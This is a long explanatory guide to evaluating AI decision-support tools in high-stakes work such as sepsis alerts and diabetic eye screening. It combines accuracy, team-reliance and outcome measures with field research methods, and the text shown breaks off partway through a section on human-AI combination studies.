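# Evaluating AI Decision Support in High-Stakes Work: Combining Performance Measures with Field Research

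## AI advice, human decisions and why accuracy alone is not enough

An AI decision-support system is software that gives a prediction, an alert or a recommendation to a person who makes the final decision. On a hospital ward, it may alert staff when a patient's readings suggest sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A judge may see a score for the chance that a defendant will be rearrested, and a child-welfare worker may see one for the chance that someone will report a family again. In full automation, no person decides the individual case. An implanted defibrillator, for example, delivers a shock without waiting for a cardiologist to decide.

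The line between AI advice and human decisions is less firm in practice than on paper. A nurse who has ten seconds for each alert and a caseworker who must justify in writing every departure from the score both formally make the decision, but the software's output may in effect determine most of their cases. An evaluator has to find out how much the person really decides.

Work is high-stakes when a wrong decision can cause someone to lose their life, health, liberty or family. People often do this work under time pressure, so they read advice quickly or skip it, and a test without that pressure will miss this. They are also accountable to courts, regulators and employers. This can make them more likely to follow the advice, because an error is easier to defend if the software made it too, or less likely if they expect to take the blame alone. Feedback comes late or never. A radiologist may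 learn only years later that a scan showed an early tumour, and a child-welfare worker who closes a report may never hear of the family again. Without feedback, professionals cannot learn from experience when to trust a tool. Missing feedback also makes evaluation harder, because evaluators need a reference standard, such as an expert panel or a later test, to decide which answer counts as correct.

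### What coal mining has to do with it

The practice of studying a tool together with the work around it goes back to British coal mines. In 1949 the Tavistock Institute, a research body in London, began field projects in the newly nationalized industry. Eric Trist, a founding member of the institute, recalled in *The evolution of socio-technical systems* (1981) that productivity had not kept pace with mechanization. Men were leaving for the factories, and absence among those who stayed averaged 20%. *Some social and psychological consequences of the Longwall Method of coal-getting* (1951), by Trist and his colleague Ken Bamforth, a former miner, examined the technique that had come in with the machines.

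Before mechanization, small groups of miners took responsibility for the whole cycle of getting coal and largely ran themselves. Longwall working opened up a much longer coal face and split the cycle over three shifts, with each man doing a single task. Supervisors took over the coordination from the groups. The technique did not deliver the expected gains, and the researchers traced much of the trouble to the loss of the groups. Trist concluded that economic performance depends on how well people and equipment fit each other, and proposed that researchers treat a workplace as a "socio-technical system".

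Trist, Higgin and colleagues later compared two longwall units that worked the same seam with the same cutting technology. *Alternative Work Organizations*, a revision of two chapters of their 1963 book, reports the results. In one unit, 38 men worked in 14 groups, each with a single main task and its own pay. In the other, 41 men formed one team, shared their pay equally and rotated through tasks and shifts. The divided unit reached 67% of the output that the researchers estimated it could produce, and the single team reached 95%. Absence was 20.0% of possible shifts in the divided unit and 8.2% in the team. The comparison covers only two units, the men were not randomly assigned to them, and the output figures are not adjusted for the divided unit's poorer haulage.

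The account of how the divided unit fell behind is at least as useful to an evaluator as the totals. The men who undercut the coal were paid by the yard and did not mind leaving coal behind for the next group to dig out. The loaders focused on tonnage and gave little thought to how their roof supports would hinder the men who moved the conveyor. Each group could do well on its own measure while the unit lagged, and a quarter of all time at the face was spent on work that one group had created for another.

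Allsop and Wray argue in *The Rise and Fall of Autonomous Group Working* that miners' group autonomy survived several new technologies and ended only with full automation and the surveillance that came with it. Mechanization alone may therefore have done less damage than the Tavistock account suggests. Either way, a new technique can be sound and still fail to improve the work, because it changes who does what, who talks to whom and who answers for the result. A socio-technical evaluation therefore examines the tool together with the people who use it, their tasks, and the rules and organization they work under.

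AI tools can fail in the same way. *Sociotechnical Challenges of Machine Learning in Healthcare and Social Welfare* (Reinmund, Kunze and Jirotka, 2026) lists eleven kinds of mismatch between these tools and care work, drawing on fieldwork in an English fall-prevention programme, 22 earlier long-term studies and workshops with practitioners. An accuracy test would not have revealed two of the problems it describes. In one of the earlier studies, clinicians rarely received the medical histories the software generated, because overworked nurses had no time to print and deliver them. In child welfare, caseworkers cared most about immediate danger, while the tool predicted the long-term risk of another referral.

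### Three levels of evaluation

Standalone performance is how well the AI does on a set of cases with no person involved. For a tool that detects a condition, evaluators usually report sensitivity, the share of people with the condition whom the tool flags, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the tool does not flag. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have sepsis. A tool that flags 80 of those 100 has a sensitivity of 80%, and if it does not flag 810 of the other 900, its specificity is 90%. Although both figures look good, 90 of the ward's 170 alarms would be false, and nurses who learn that most alarms are false may stop answering them.

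Team performance is the quality of the decisions people make with the AI's advice, so it includes what the nurses then do. It depends on appropriate reliance, which means following the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Many buyers of decision support hope for complementarity, where the person and the AI together do better than either does alone. A high standalone score does not guarantee this. The tool may be right mainly on cases the staff would have got right anyway, or its errors may be the kind that staff find hardest to spot.

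End outcomes are what finally happens to the people affected, such as recovery, death or rearrest. A better decision may not improve these outcomes, because they also depend on the rest of the organization. An alert may lead a doctor to order antibiotics an hour sooner, but the pharmacy may deliver them no sooner than before, or they may arrive sooner only for patients who would have recovered anyway. Process measures, which describe how people did the work (errors in records, for example, or adherence to guidelines), can help show where the benefit was lost. They cannot replace end outcomes, because staff can follow a guideline perfectly without improving patients' health.

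Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind drew a similar distinction in *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* between methods centred on the model, those centred on the people using it and those that capture wider social effects. They observed that evaluators often assessed the technology in isolation, which left open, for example, whether a user who receives false information will believe it or notice the error.

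### Accurate models, unhelped users

A large experiment from February 2026 shows how much standalone and team performance can differ. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 adult members of the public in the United Kingdom. Each participant worked through one or two of ten written medical scenarios as if the symptoms had started at home. They listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms and chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to an ambulance. For the reference standard, three doctors agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four other doctors supplied the relevant conditions.

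The study was a randomized trial, which assigns people to groups by chance. If a researcher tosses a coin for each of 200 patients to decide who gets a tool, the two groups will have roughly similar numbers of smokers, and will also be roughly similar in ways nobody recorded. If the groups later differ by more than chance would likely explain, that suggests the tool had an effect. This study randomly assigned each participant to one of three large language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, whose members used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

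When given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. Participants using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group at naming the right course of action, and worse at naming relevant conditions. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of participants using the models (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13).

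Evaluation studies often report odds ratios and confidence intervals. Odds compare successes with failures. If 50 of 100 people in one group succeed, their odds are 50 to 50, or 1; if 25 of 100 succeed in another group, their odds are 25 to 75, or one third. The odds ratio is 3 even though the success rate has only doubled, so an odds ratio of 3 does not mean "three times as likely". A confidence interval shows how precise an estimate is. If researchers repeated a study many times and calculated a 95% interval the same way each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. A tool that is right on 80 of 100 test cases has a 95% interval of roughly 71% to 87%, while one that is right on 800 of 1,000 has a narrower interval of about 77% to 82%. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference between the groups. The interval in the trial lies wholly above 1, so chance is a poor explanation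 for the control group's lead.

To find where the models' knowledge got lost, Bean and colleagues then searched the conversations for relevant conditions and compared the result with what the models had produced from the full scenario.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Named one in conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
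| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Much of the loss came before the model gave any advice. In 16 of 30 sampled conversations, users began with only part of the necessary information, and they added further symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. The standalone test skipped this step because the researchers gave the models a complete description, which a real user would have had to put together. The test would also have been a poor guide for choosing among the three models, because Command R+ scored lowest alone and highest in conversation, although the margins of error in conversation overlap.

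The rest of the loss came when users chose among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, of which only 34.0% were correct. Users chose hardly better than chance, as 38.7% of the conditions in their final answers were correct. So they often left out a correct condition that the model had mentioned.

Cheaper tests without human participants did not reveal the problem. In several cases, models scored above 80% on medical licensing exam questions matched to a scenario, while people using those models scored below 20% on the scenario itself. Bean and colleagues also had language models play the patients. These simulated users named relevant conditions in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real users did, and their scores on each scenario were unrelated to real users' scores.

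The participants read about symptoms without the fear or urgency of having them, and newer models have long since overtaken the three in the trial. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but left open whether users would benefit. The figures also do not apply to professionals, who know which symptoms matter and can judge a list of diagnoses. But accurate AI does not always help professionals either. Bean and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which radiologists with AI help read chest X-rays no better than radiologists without it, and both did worse than the AI alone.

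### How rarely anyone measures end outcomes

Evidence on end outcomes is scarce even in medicine, which has stricter habits of testing than most fields that use decision support. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for registered trials linked to every AI-enabled device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorized by 5 December 2025. They found trials for 34 of the 1,357 devices (2.5%), and 12 of the 34 had posted results. Three trials had a patient-centred outcome as their main measure, such as death, serious illness or the ability to function in daily life. Another 28 measured diagnostic accuracy or a surrogate (a stand-in such as a physiological reading), and the remaining three used process measures.

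Radiology accounts for 1,059 of the devices but three of those with trials. Regulation partly explains this. Most of the devices reached the market through a route that requires the maker to show that a product is substantially equivalent to an existing one, but does not require a prospective trial, which follows cases forward from the start of the study.

The count missed unregistered studies and, because some of the FDA's summary pages were inaccessible, probably some trial links as well. Abulibdeh and colleagues describe all 34 trials as prospective, but their breakdown of designs lists four as retrospective. They did not separate devices that advise a person from devices that act alone, and they had no comparison group of devices without AI. The count also does not show that only three devices help patients, because for nearly all the others the public record does not show whether they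 do.

Even a tool's standalone performance can be worse than expected when it is used outside the organization that developed it. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite an external evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model, which more than half of US hospitals had deployed. The model missed 67% of patients with sepsis while producing alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients.

### The order of the tasks

To learn whether AI advice improves the work, an evaluator first has to find out who makes the decisions, when, and with what information. Only then can the evaluator choose sensible outcome measures for the person and the AI together. Laboratory and simulator studies come next, since they can test team performance without putting anyone at risk. In the next stage, silent running, the AI runs on live cases and the evaluator records its output without showing it to the decision-maker. This tests the AI's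 standalone performance on real workplace data. The tool then enters a cautious first period of live use, with monitoring that continues for as long as the tool is used. After that first period, a field trial becomes reasonable, often a cluster-randomized trial, which assigns groups, such as all patients of one clinician, to have the AI or not.

In some fields, evaluators also face selective labels, which are outcomes that are missing because of the decision itself. For example, nobody learns what a detained person would have done if released. Comparing the person, the AI and the pair then requires extra assumptions. A trial can also show that a tool failed without showing why, so many evaluators run a mixed-methods study, in which they collect both numbers and qualitative material, such as observations and interviews, and plan how each will inform the other. They need to make that plan before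 the trial begins, because they can't observe afterwards how the nurses responded to the alerts.

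## Studying the work before choosing what to measure

A field study that prepares an evaluation has five steps:

1. Identify the decision that the AI should improve, and who really makes it.
2. Watch people make it.
3. Record what they know that the AI does not.
4. Find out when the advice would arrive, and whether it could still change anything.
5. Write down every step from the advice to the end outcome, with the assumption each step makes.

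Google's diabetic eye screening tool is a useful example to follow through these steps because researchers have studied it on stored images, in a few clinics and in large-scale use.

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can cause blindness if it isn't caught early. According to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (MIT Technology Review, 2020), Thailand had around 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists. Its health ministry wanted to screen 60% of these patients every year. Nurses photographed patients' eyes at check-ups and sent the images to a specialist elsewhere. Google's system could in principle give a result in less than ten minutes. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) notes that the system had a sensitivity of 96.9% and a specificity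 of 95.6% for moderate or worse disease on stored images from Thai screening. That test used only images that were clear enough to grade.

*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) examines what happened when nurses used the system with patients. Over eight months, the researchers regularly visited 11 clinics in two provinces, where they interviewed nurses and watched them screen patients. A study of the system's accuracy ran at the same time.

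The system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Its designers had set it to refuse any image below a certain quality, and nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. The system also processed each image over the internet, and the connection was slow in several clinics. One nurse said patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic had screened only ten in the first two hours. Patients with a rejected image had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for anyone without a car or time off work. Nurses sometimes believed a rejected image showed a healthy eye, and they lost time retaking or editing it.

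A commentary, *AI in the "Real World"* (2020), blamed the failures on a poor understanding of how the clinics worked and argued that nurses and patients could have prevented the oversights. That seems right about the lighting and the internet, which someone could have checked in a short visit. But the fieldwork did lead the team to change the protocol, as Beede describes in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (2020). Eye specialists began reviewing each rejected image with the patient's records, whereas previously every such patient had been referred automatically. Google staff studied Google's own product in clinics that had agreed to take part, so clinics with less support might well have had more trouble.

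### Who decides, what they know and when advice can help

Officially, the Thai nurses took the picture and an ophthalmologist decided on referral, but the nurses also made a first assessment themselves. Most told Beede and colleagues that they could recognize retinopathy but not judge how severe it was. An evaluator could therefore expect advice on severity to help them more than a simple yes or no. Several nurses also wanted to use the results to convince doctors who dismissed their readings. "They don't believe us," one explained. The advice may therefore need to persuade someone other than the person using the software. Under the original protocol, the software in effect made the referral decision for rejected images on its own.

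The next thing to record is the information people have that the software lacks. Reinmund and colleagues call such information "hidden predictors" and give visual cues and patient history as examples. A clinician from a neurological intensive care unit said that protecting the brain sometimes took priority over the blood-pressure targets in sepsis protocols. A clinician who rejects the software's advice for a reason like this may be right. If the evaluator later builds test cases from records that omit the reason, the clinician will look worse and the AI will look better than they would on the ward.

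Without observing the work, it is hard to tell when advice could change a decision. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026) studied sepsis treatment in intensive care. When clinicians first suspected sepsis, they gave fluids, antibiotics and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) largely by protocol, and advice was unlikely to change what they did. But doctors varied a great deal in how much fluid they gave and when they withdrew treatments as a patient recovered. A trial of advice on the initial treatment could find no effect even if the advice were excellent.

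### The chain from advice to outcome

The last step is to list everything that must happen before the advice can benefit anyone. For eye screening, the sequence might look like this.

| Step | What it assumes | What to look for in the field |
|---|---|---|
| The nurse photographs the eye | The image is good enough to read | Lighting, queues, older patients, retakes |
| The system returns a result | It arrives while the patient is still there | Connection speed at the busiest hour |
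| The result is correct | The clinic's patients and cameras resemble those in earlier tests | Camera models, other eye diseases |
| The nurse refers the patient | The nurse accepts the result and no doctor overrules it | Who can veto a referral, and how often they do |
| The patient attends | They can travel, take time off and pay | Distance, transport, missed appointments |
| A specialist treats the patient in time | There is a free appointment | Length of the waiting list |
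| The patient keeps their sight | Treatment works at this stage of the disease | Usually medical trials, not fieldwork |

Rough figures can then show which step to measure separately. Suppose that 100 people with serious retinopathy come for screening. The system can read the images of 80 and flags 91% of them, or 73 people. It also refers the 20 whose images it cannot read, for a total of 93 referrals. If half of those referred attend, about 46 see a specialist. Raising the sensitivity to 97% would increase that number to 49, while raising attendance to 70% would increase it to 65, a larger gain that an evaluation of accuracy alone would miss.

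Later research on eye screening has mostly confirmed that accuracy was the technology's strength. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. The system's sensitivity for sight-threatening disease was 91.4%, compared with 84.8% for the specialists who checked the images, and specificity was almost identical.

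Image quality is still a problem. Google's system had screened more than 600,000 patients in India when Brant and colleagues checked a random sample of 4,537. The system found 97.0% of severe cases among the gradable images, but it called 20.9% of all images ungradable, compared with 13.1% for expert graders. For patients over 60, the ungradable share was about a third. The share is high partly because the developers chose a strict quality threshold to protect the accuracy of the readings that followed. A clinic can lower the threshold if it accepts more errors.

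More patients seem to attend their referral after AI screening. Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues (2026), in *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways*, pooled six studies and found that patients were 1.89 times as likely to attend (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 3.03). The results varied widely, and much of the gain probably came from things other than the AI. One US trial compared 25 young people whom the AI had flagged with 83 whom staff had referred routinely, so the first group had a much stronger reason to go. In a Thai study, the AI group also received text reminders.

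The cleanest comparison in the review comes from a trial in Rwanda, where the AI graded everyone and researchers randomly assigned patients who needed referral to get their results immediately or after three to five days. Of those who got immediate results, 51.5% attended their referral, compared with 39.6% of those who got delayed results. A human grader in the room could have given results just as quickly, so the trial supports measuring how long patients wait for a result.

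A newer trial also examined unnecessary referrals, which had frustrated the Thai nurses. HealthDay (2026) reported that Zhang and colleagues used AI to read detailed retinal scans of 276 patients whose first screening had suggested swelling at the centre of the retina. This second check was noninferior to standard practice, meaning it was not worse by more than a margin the researchers had set in advance, and it could reduce unnecessary referrals.

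### Four ways to study a decision

In plain observation, a researcher watches ordinary work and notes who is present, what they look at and in what order, whom they ask and what interrupts them. This reveals workarounds that people no longer notice and so would never mention. It does not show why people act as they do. A nurse who glances at a score and carries on may have agreed with it, rejected it or not read it. People may also work more carefully while someone watches, and a rare emergency may not happen during the visit.

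In contextual inquiry, researchers watch people work and ask them questions as they go. Because each question concerns something that has just happened ("Why did you check that chart again?"), the answer depends less on memory. Sivaraman and colleagues used this method in the intensive care units of four hospitals, where two researchers joined six teams on morning rounds. A team typically saw five to ten patients in two hours, and the researchers asked questions when they could. However, a question can change the next decision, and nobody can answer one during an emergency. A few mornings of observation also cannot show how common a practice is.

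Interviews are better for learning about people's reasons, past incidents, and worries they will not voice in front of colleagues. Most field researchers use semi-structured interviews, in which they prepare the topics but also follow up on whatever the person raises. People often describe their work as tidier than it is, so it helps to ask about a particular case. "Tell me about the last patient you referred" gets a more useful answer than "How do you decide on referrals?" In the intensive care study, the interviews took place right after rounds, lasted only 10 to 20 minutes, and covered that day's hardest cases.

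In a think-aloud session, someone works through a case and says what they are thinking. Researchers can give every participant the same cases, which is impossible on a ward, and hear which options each person considered and dropped. But talking can slow people down or make them more methodical, and an expert who recognizes a pattern instantly may have little to say about it. People's accounts of what influenced them are also unreliable. Participants in the intensive care study often agreed with a piece of AI information and then denied that it had affected their decision. The researchers cautiously did not count these cases as influence, so they may have missed some cases where the AI did affect the decision.

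### From the ward to the think-aloud session

Sivaraman and colleagues treated an AI display as a set of "reasoning cues", separate pieces of information that might each affect a decision. They designed eight cues, including a risk score, a list of the patient's unusual features, a recommended plan and a count of the actions other clinicians had taken for similar patients.

The ward visits showed that clinicians most wanted help with complicated patients. For the second study, the researchers therefore searched hospital records for people with abnormal readings in several organs, and then for situations that a sepsis expert had described as typical of hard cases. They chose four cases. The visits also showed how differently doctors worked, even within one hospital system, so the researchers tested a broad range of cues.

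Twenty-five physicians in specialist training then worked through the four cases by video call, each using a different AI display for three cases and no AI for the fourth. One patient was a man in his seventies whose breathing was getting worse, possibly because of too much fluid. Of the 19 physicians whose display mentioned diuretics (drugs that remove fluid), 12 considered giving them and nine of those did. Only one of the six physicians without AI considered them. Seeing diuretics mentioned made physicians more likely to consider them, and what the display said about the drugs made little difference.

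We do not know whether that was good for the patient, because the study did not measure decision quality. Groups this small can also differ by chance. The study does provide a specific hypothesis for a larger experiment to test. The researchers had chosen cases for their complexity, but many participants found them quite straightforward, so anyone building test cases should try them on a few practitioners first.

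Using both methods also helped correct the findings from each. On the wards, clinicians liked the idea of an AI that would interrupt their habits and make them pause. In the think-aloud sessions, participants wanted such a prompt only after they had formed their own impression. An evaluator who had only the first set of interviews might have tested the prompt too early.

### Sites, participants and analysis

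Evaluators cannot visit enough places in a field study to represent a whole country statistically, so they should choose sites that differ in ways likely to matter. For eye screening, they would need at least one clinic with a poor internet connection, one far from a specialist and one with an older population. At each site, they should include the people who make the decision, those who prepare the information for it and those who carry it out, on both day and night shifts. They should also include patients, who know why they miss appointments.

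Researchers usually stop interviewing at saturation, the point at which new interviews no longer change their account of the work. A simple way to judge this is to list what each interview added and stop when several in a row have added nothing important. This can mislead if everyone interviewed is alike. Ten nurses in one well-equipped clinic will soon repeat each other, and none of them will mention the slow connection that other clinics may have. Researchers therefore need to reach saturation for each role and each type of site.

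Researchers then code the transcripts by attaching short labels to passages so they can compare what different people said. A physician's remark that they would not have thought of diuretics might get the labels "new option" and "prompted by AI". In the think-aloud study, at least two researchers coded each transcript and settled disagreements by discussion. They labelled each hypothesis, uncertainty and plan, and noted which cue the physician had seen, so they could trace a change of mind to something on the screen. Two coders can still miss the same thing. The number of codes also doesn't measure how common something is, because talkative participants produce more of them.

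The people who do the work should have a chance to correct the evaluator's account of it. Reinmund and colleagues took their list of eleven problems to 15 practitioners in five workshops. Each participant first sorted the problems alone by when they would arise during the use of a tool, and then the group discussed the disagreements. Sorting alone first makes it harder for the most senior person to decide the answer for everyone. Practitioners may still approve a draft out of politeness, or object to a true description of a shortcut that embarrasses them, so an evaluator should weigh objections against the field notes before changing the account.

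### Turning field notes into test scenarios

Laboratory tests need specific cases, and two evaluations that use very different cases are hard to compare. *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* (Choong, Greene and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard way to produce these cases. The team, from NIST (the US standards institute) and Carnegie Mellon University, started with a worksheet covering the use case, the sector, the direct and indirect users, the intended outcomes, the expected good and bad impacts, and the metrics. Seventeen experts from US financial services discussed it in online meetings of about an hour. These discussions produced six use cases, such as drafting credit memos and filing reports of suspicious activity.

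The researchers then used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to expand these into 107 scenarios. It first wrote titles and one-sentence descriptions, then the users, outcomes, benefits, risks and metrics, and finally a short story and an objective for the evaluator. Two team members checked the output of each stage before the next began, so that an unrealistic title would not lead to an unrealistic scenario. The questions for judging the finished scenarios include whether the story has enough context and whether the objective is measurable. The team has not yet formally tested these questions with experts.

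This method makes scenarios consistent, but nobody observed the work, so the scenarios can be no more accurate than what was said in the meetings. The experts chose their own "top" uses, all internal to the bank, perhaps because customer-facing uses felt too risky to discuss. Scenarios based on field notes can use the same elements and include the details that determine whether a tool helps. A scenario from the Thai clinics might read as follows.

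| Element | Example from eye screening |
|---|---|
| Direct user | A nurse who can recognize retinopathy but not grade it |
| Indirect users | The patient, the remote specialist |
| Intended outcome | The right patients reach a specialist soon enough for treatment |
| Possible harm | A wasted day of travel, or a missed case |
| Metrics | Correct referrals, time per patient, number of retakes |
| Story | The room is bright and 30 people are waiting. The system rejects the image of a 68-year-old with no car, and the nurse thinks the eye looks healthy. |
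| Objective | Find out whether the nurse retakes the image, refers the patient or asks a specialist, and whether that choice is right |

A test built only from clear images would never include this patient.

### Common failures

Evaluators often interview managers because they are easy to reach and can speak for the whole service. Managers know why the organization bought the tool and what it cost, but they may not know how staff make decisions during a night shift. Reinmund and colleagues observed that managers' priorities, such as long-term savings, often determine what a tool predicts before anyone considers what frontline staff need. An evaluator who talks only to managers is likely to choose measures that reflect the same priorities. Reinmund and colleagues conducted their own 53 fieldwork interviews with data scientists, project managers, consultants and service administrators, so their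 later workshops with practitioners are an important part of their evidence.

Another mistake is to describe the official procedure as if it were the practice. Beede and colleagues found that nurses in Thailand typically emailed normal-looking images to a specialist in batches covering several weeks, and usually got a reply within one or two weeks. Some nurses sent suspicious images by instant message and had an answer in days, sometimes hours. MIT Technology Review gave the wait for a specialist's reading as up to ten weeks. For patients whom a nurse already suspected of having the disease, the AI would save much less time than that official figure implies. Comparing the written procedure with the times on a dozen recent cases will usually reveal such a gap.

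Studying only willing sites is harder to avoid, because nobody can observe a clinic that refuses. Choong and colleagues recruited their experts by email from a group already interested in AI, and all six intensive care teams worked in one academic hospital system. Enthusiastic sites tend to have better equipment and someone who will quietly fix problems, so the tool looks easier to use than it is. Evaluators can at least record which sites declined and call each one briefly to ask why. If several say they have no one to take the photographs, the chain should include photography as a step that fails before the AI produces any advice.

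## Choosing outcome measures for people and AI together

An evaluator who has written out the steps from advice to outcome can measure something at each one. In the Thai eye clinics, an evaluator could record how many referrals were right, how long each patient took, how often nurses overruled the software or how many patients kept their sight. These measures often give conflicting results, and each can make a tool look better or worse than it is.

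| Measure | What it shows | What it costs | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team accuracy, weighted by the cost of each error | Whether decisions improve | A reference standard for every case and agreement on how bad each error is | Without weights, a missed cancer counts the same as a needless recall |
| Time | Whether the work speeds up | Little, if the software logs it | Faster decisions may be worse, or the delay may move to a later step |
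| Workload | How demanding the work feels | A short questionnaire after each session | People who volunteered for the tool may rate it kindly |
| Reliance | Whether people follow good advice and reject bad advice | An unaided decision on every case before the advice appears | A simple agreement rate also rises when people follow wrong advice |
| Trust | What people think of the tool | A questionnaire | People can trust a tool that is wrong, or follow one they distrust |
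| Process measures | How staff did the work | Experts' time to read records | Staff may write better notes without giving better care |
| End outcomes | Whether the people affected are better off | Many cases and a long wait | Much else affects the outcome, so a real benefit is easy to miss |
| Differences between groups | Who gains and who loses | Enough cases in every group | Small groups differ by chance |

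End outcomes matter most, but measuring them well can take very large samples. If a tool cut deaths from 10% to 9%, a trial would need about 13,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a rise in correct decisions from 80% to 86% would take about 600 cases in each group. Some end outcomes are also missing because of selective labels, meaning that the decision itself determines whether the outcome is observed. Many evaluators therefore settle for a process measure. Researchers evaluating an AI tool in Kenyan clinics, for example, used the number of errors in visit records.

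### Weighing errors by their cost

Suppose two clinical teams with AI advice each assess 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have sepsis. Team A misses 10 sepsis cases and treats 90 patients who do not have sepsis. Team B misses 30 cases and treats 30 patients who do not have it. Team B is more accurate, at 94% against 90%. But if missing a case does ten times as much harm as an unnecessary treatment, Team A's errors add up to 190 units of harm and Team B's to 330. Team A does less harm whenever a missed case is more than three times as harmful as an unnecessary treatment.

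Data cannot determine that weight, and patients, doctors and managers may disagree about it. An evaluator should agree on it with them before seeing results, then show whether the conclusion holds under other reasonable weights. Reporting the two kinds of error separately also lets readers apply their own weights. For example, *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, a review that pooled 23 studies, reports that clinicians' sensitivity was 66% without AI and 79% with it, while their specificity was 82% without AI and 87% with it. The overall difference was not statistically significant.

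An average can also hide a loss for some people. Suppose that staff alone are right in 80% of cases for both younger and older patients. With AI, they are right in 88% of cases for 800 younger patients and 78% for 200 older ones. The average rises to 86%, but older patients get slightly worse decisions. With only 200 older patients, the 95% confidence interval for their 78% runs from about 72% to 83%, so the apparent loss could easily be due to chance. An evaluator who has reason to expect such a difference, such as the eye screening system's frequent rejection of older patients' images, needs to recruit more people from that group at the start.

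### Complementarity and the two reliance rates

*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) treats complementarity as a yes-or-no question of whether the team beats both the person and the AI working alone. Evaluators also need to measure reliance, because the answer doesn't show how people used the AI's advice.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two rates for this. Each participant first decides alone, then sees the advice, then makes a final decision. The rates count only cases where the first decision and the advice differ and one of them is right:

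- **Relative AI reliance** = cases where the person was wrong, the AI was right and the person switched ÷ all cases where the person was wrong and the AI was right.
- **Relative self-reliance** = cases where the person was right, the AI was wrong and the person held firm ÷ all cases where the person was right and the AI was wrong.

In a hypothetical example, two teams of equally skilled people make the same 1,000 yes-or-no decisions with the same AI. People on both teams never change an answer the AI agrees with. The teams differ only in how often people keep a correct answer when the AI wrongly disagrees.

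| First decision and advice | Cases | Correct in Team 1 | Correct in Team 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 700 | 700 | 700 |
| Only the AI right | 150 | 90 | 90 |
| Only the person right | 100 | 70 | 50 |
| Both wrong | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 860 (86%) | 840 (84%) |

People alone are right in 800 cases (80%) and the AI alone in 850 (85%). A team can reach at most 95%, because in 50 cases neither has the right answer. Relative AI reliance is 60% in both teams, since people switch to the AI's answer in 90 of the 150 cases where only the AI is right. Relative self-reliance is 70% in Team 1 and 50% in Team 2. Team 1 achieves complementarity, beating the AI alone by one percentage point. Team 2 does worse than the AI alone but better than its own people without AI.

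Compared with using the AI alone, a team gains a case each time someone rejects wrong advice and loses one each time someone rejects right advice. Both teams reject right advice 60 times. Team 1 rejects wrong advice 70 times, so it finishes 10 cases ahead of the AI alone, while Team 2 rejects it 50 times and finishes 10 behind.

Measures that don't record people's unaided decisions would have missed this. The final decision matches the AI's advice in 87% of cases in Team 1 and 89% in Team 2, so the worse team appears to make more use of the tool. Counting how often people end up agreeing with correct advice doesn't distinguish the teams either, because the count is 790 of 850 cases (93%) for both. In 700 of those 790 cases, people already had the right answer before the AI gave it. This is why Schemmer and colleagues insist on recording an unaided decision first.

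They tested the rates on 200 people, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half the participants also saw which words had influenced the AI. Relative AI reliance was 38.9% with these explanations and 29.6% without, while relative self-reliance hardly differed (69.5% and 71.9%). The researchers had picked the reviews so that the AI's advice was wrong half the time. A tool worth buying would be wrong far less often, so the absolute rates are a poor guide to real work.

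Other experiments show why an evaluator should report both rates. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples made people more likely to adopt correct advice but less likely to reject wrong advice. A single combined score can hide this tradeoff. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised such a score by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons, but they did not help participants tell right advice from wrong. Participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them.

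Measuring the two rates requires an extra decision from each participant. This takes time and can change the behaviour under study, because someone who has committed to an answer may defend it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance and found that researchers still had no agreed method. Twenty of the studies used this kind of step-by-step design, and 20 had novice participants. If a first decision would be unnatural at the bedside, an evaluator can measure reliance in a simulator and measure only team performance on the ward.

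### How often the pair beats the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest early review of the question. It combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, all of which measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. To compare results across tasks, it used Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores vary. If the standard deviation is 10 points, a g of 0.5 means a difference of 5 points.

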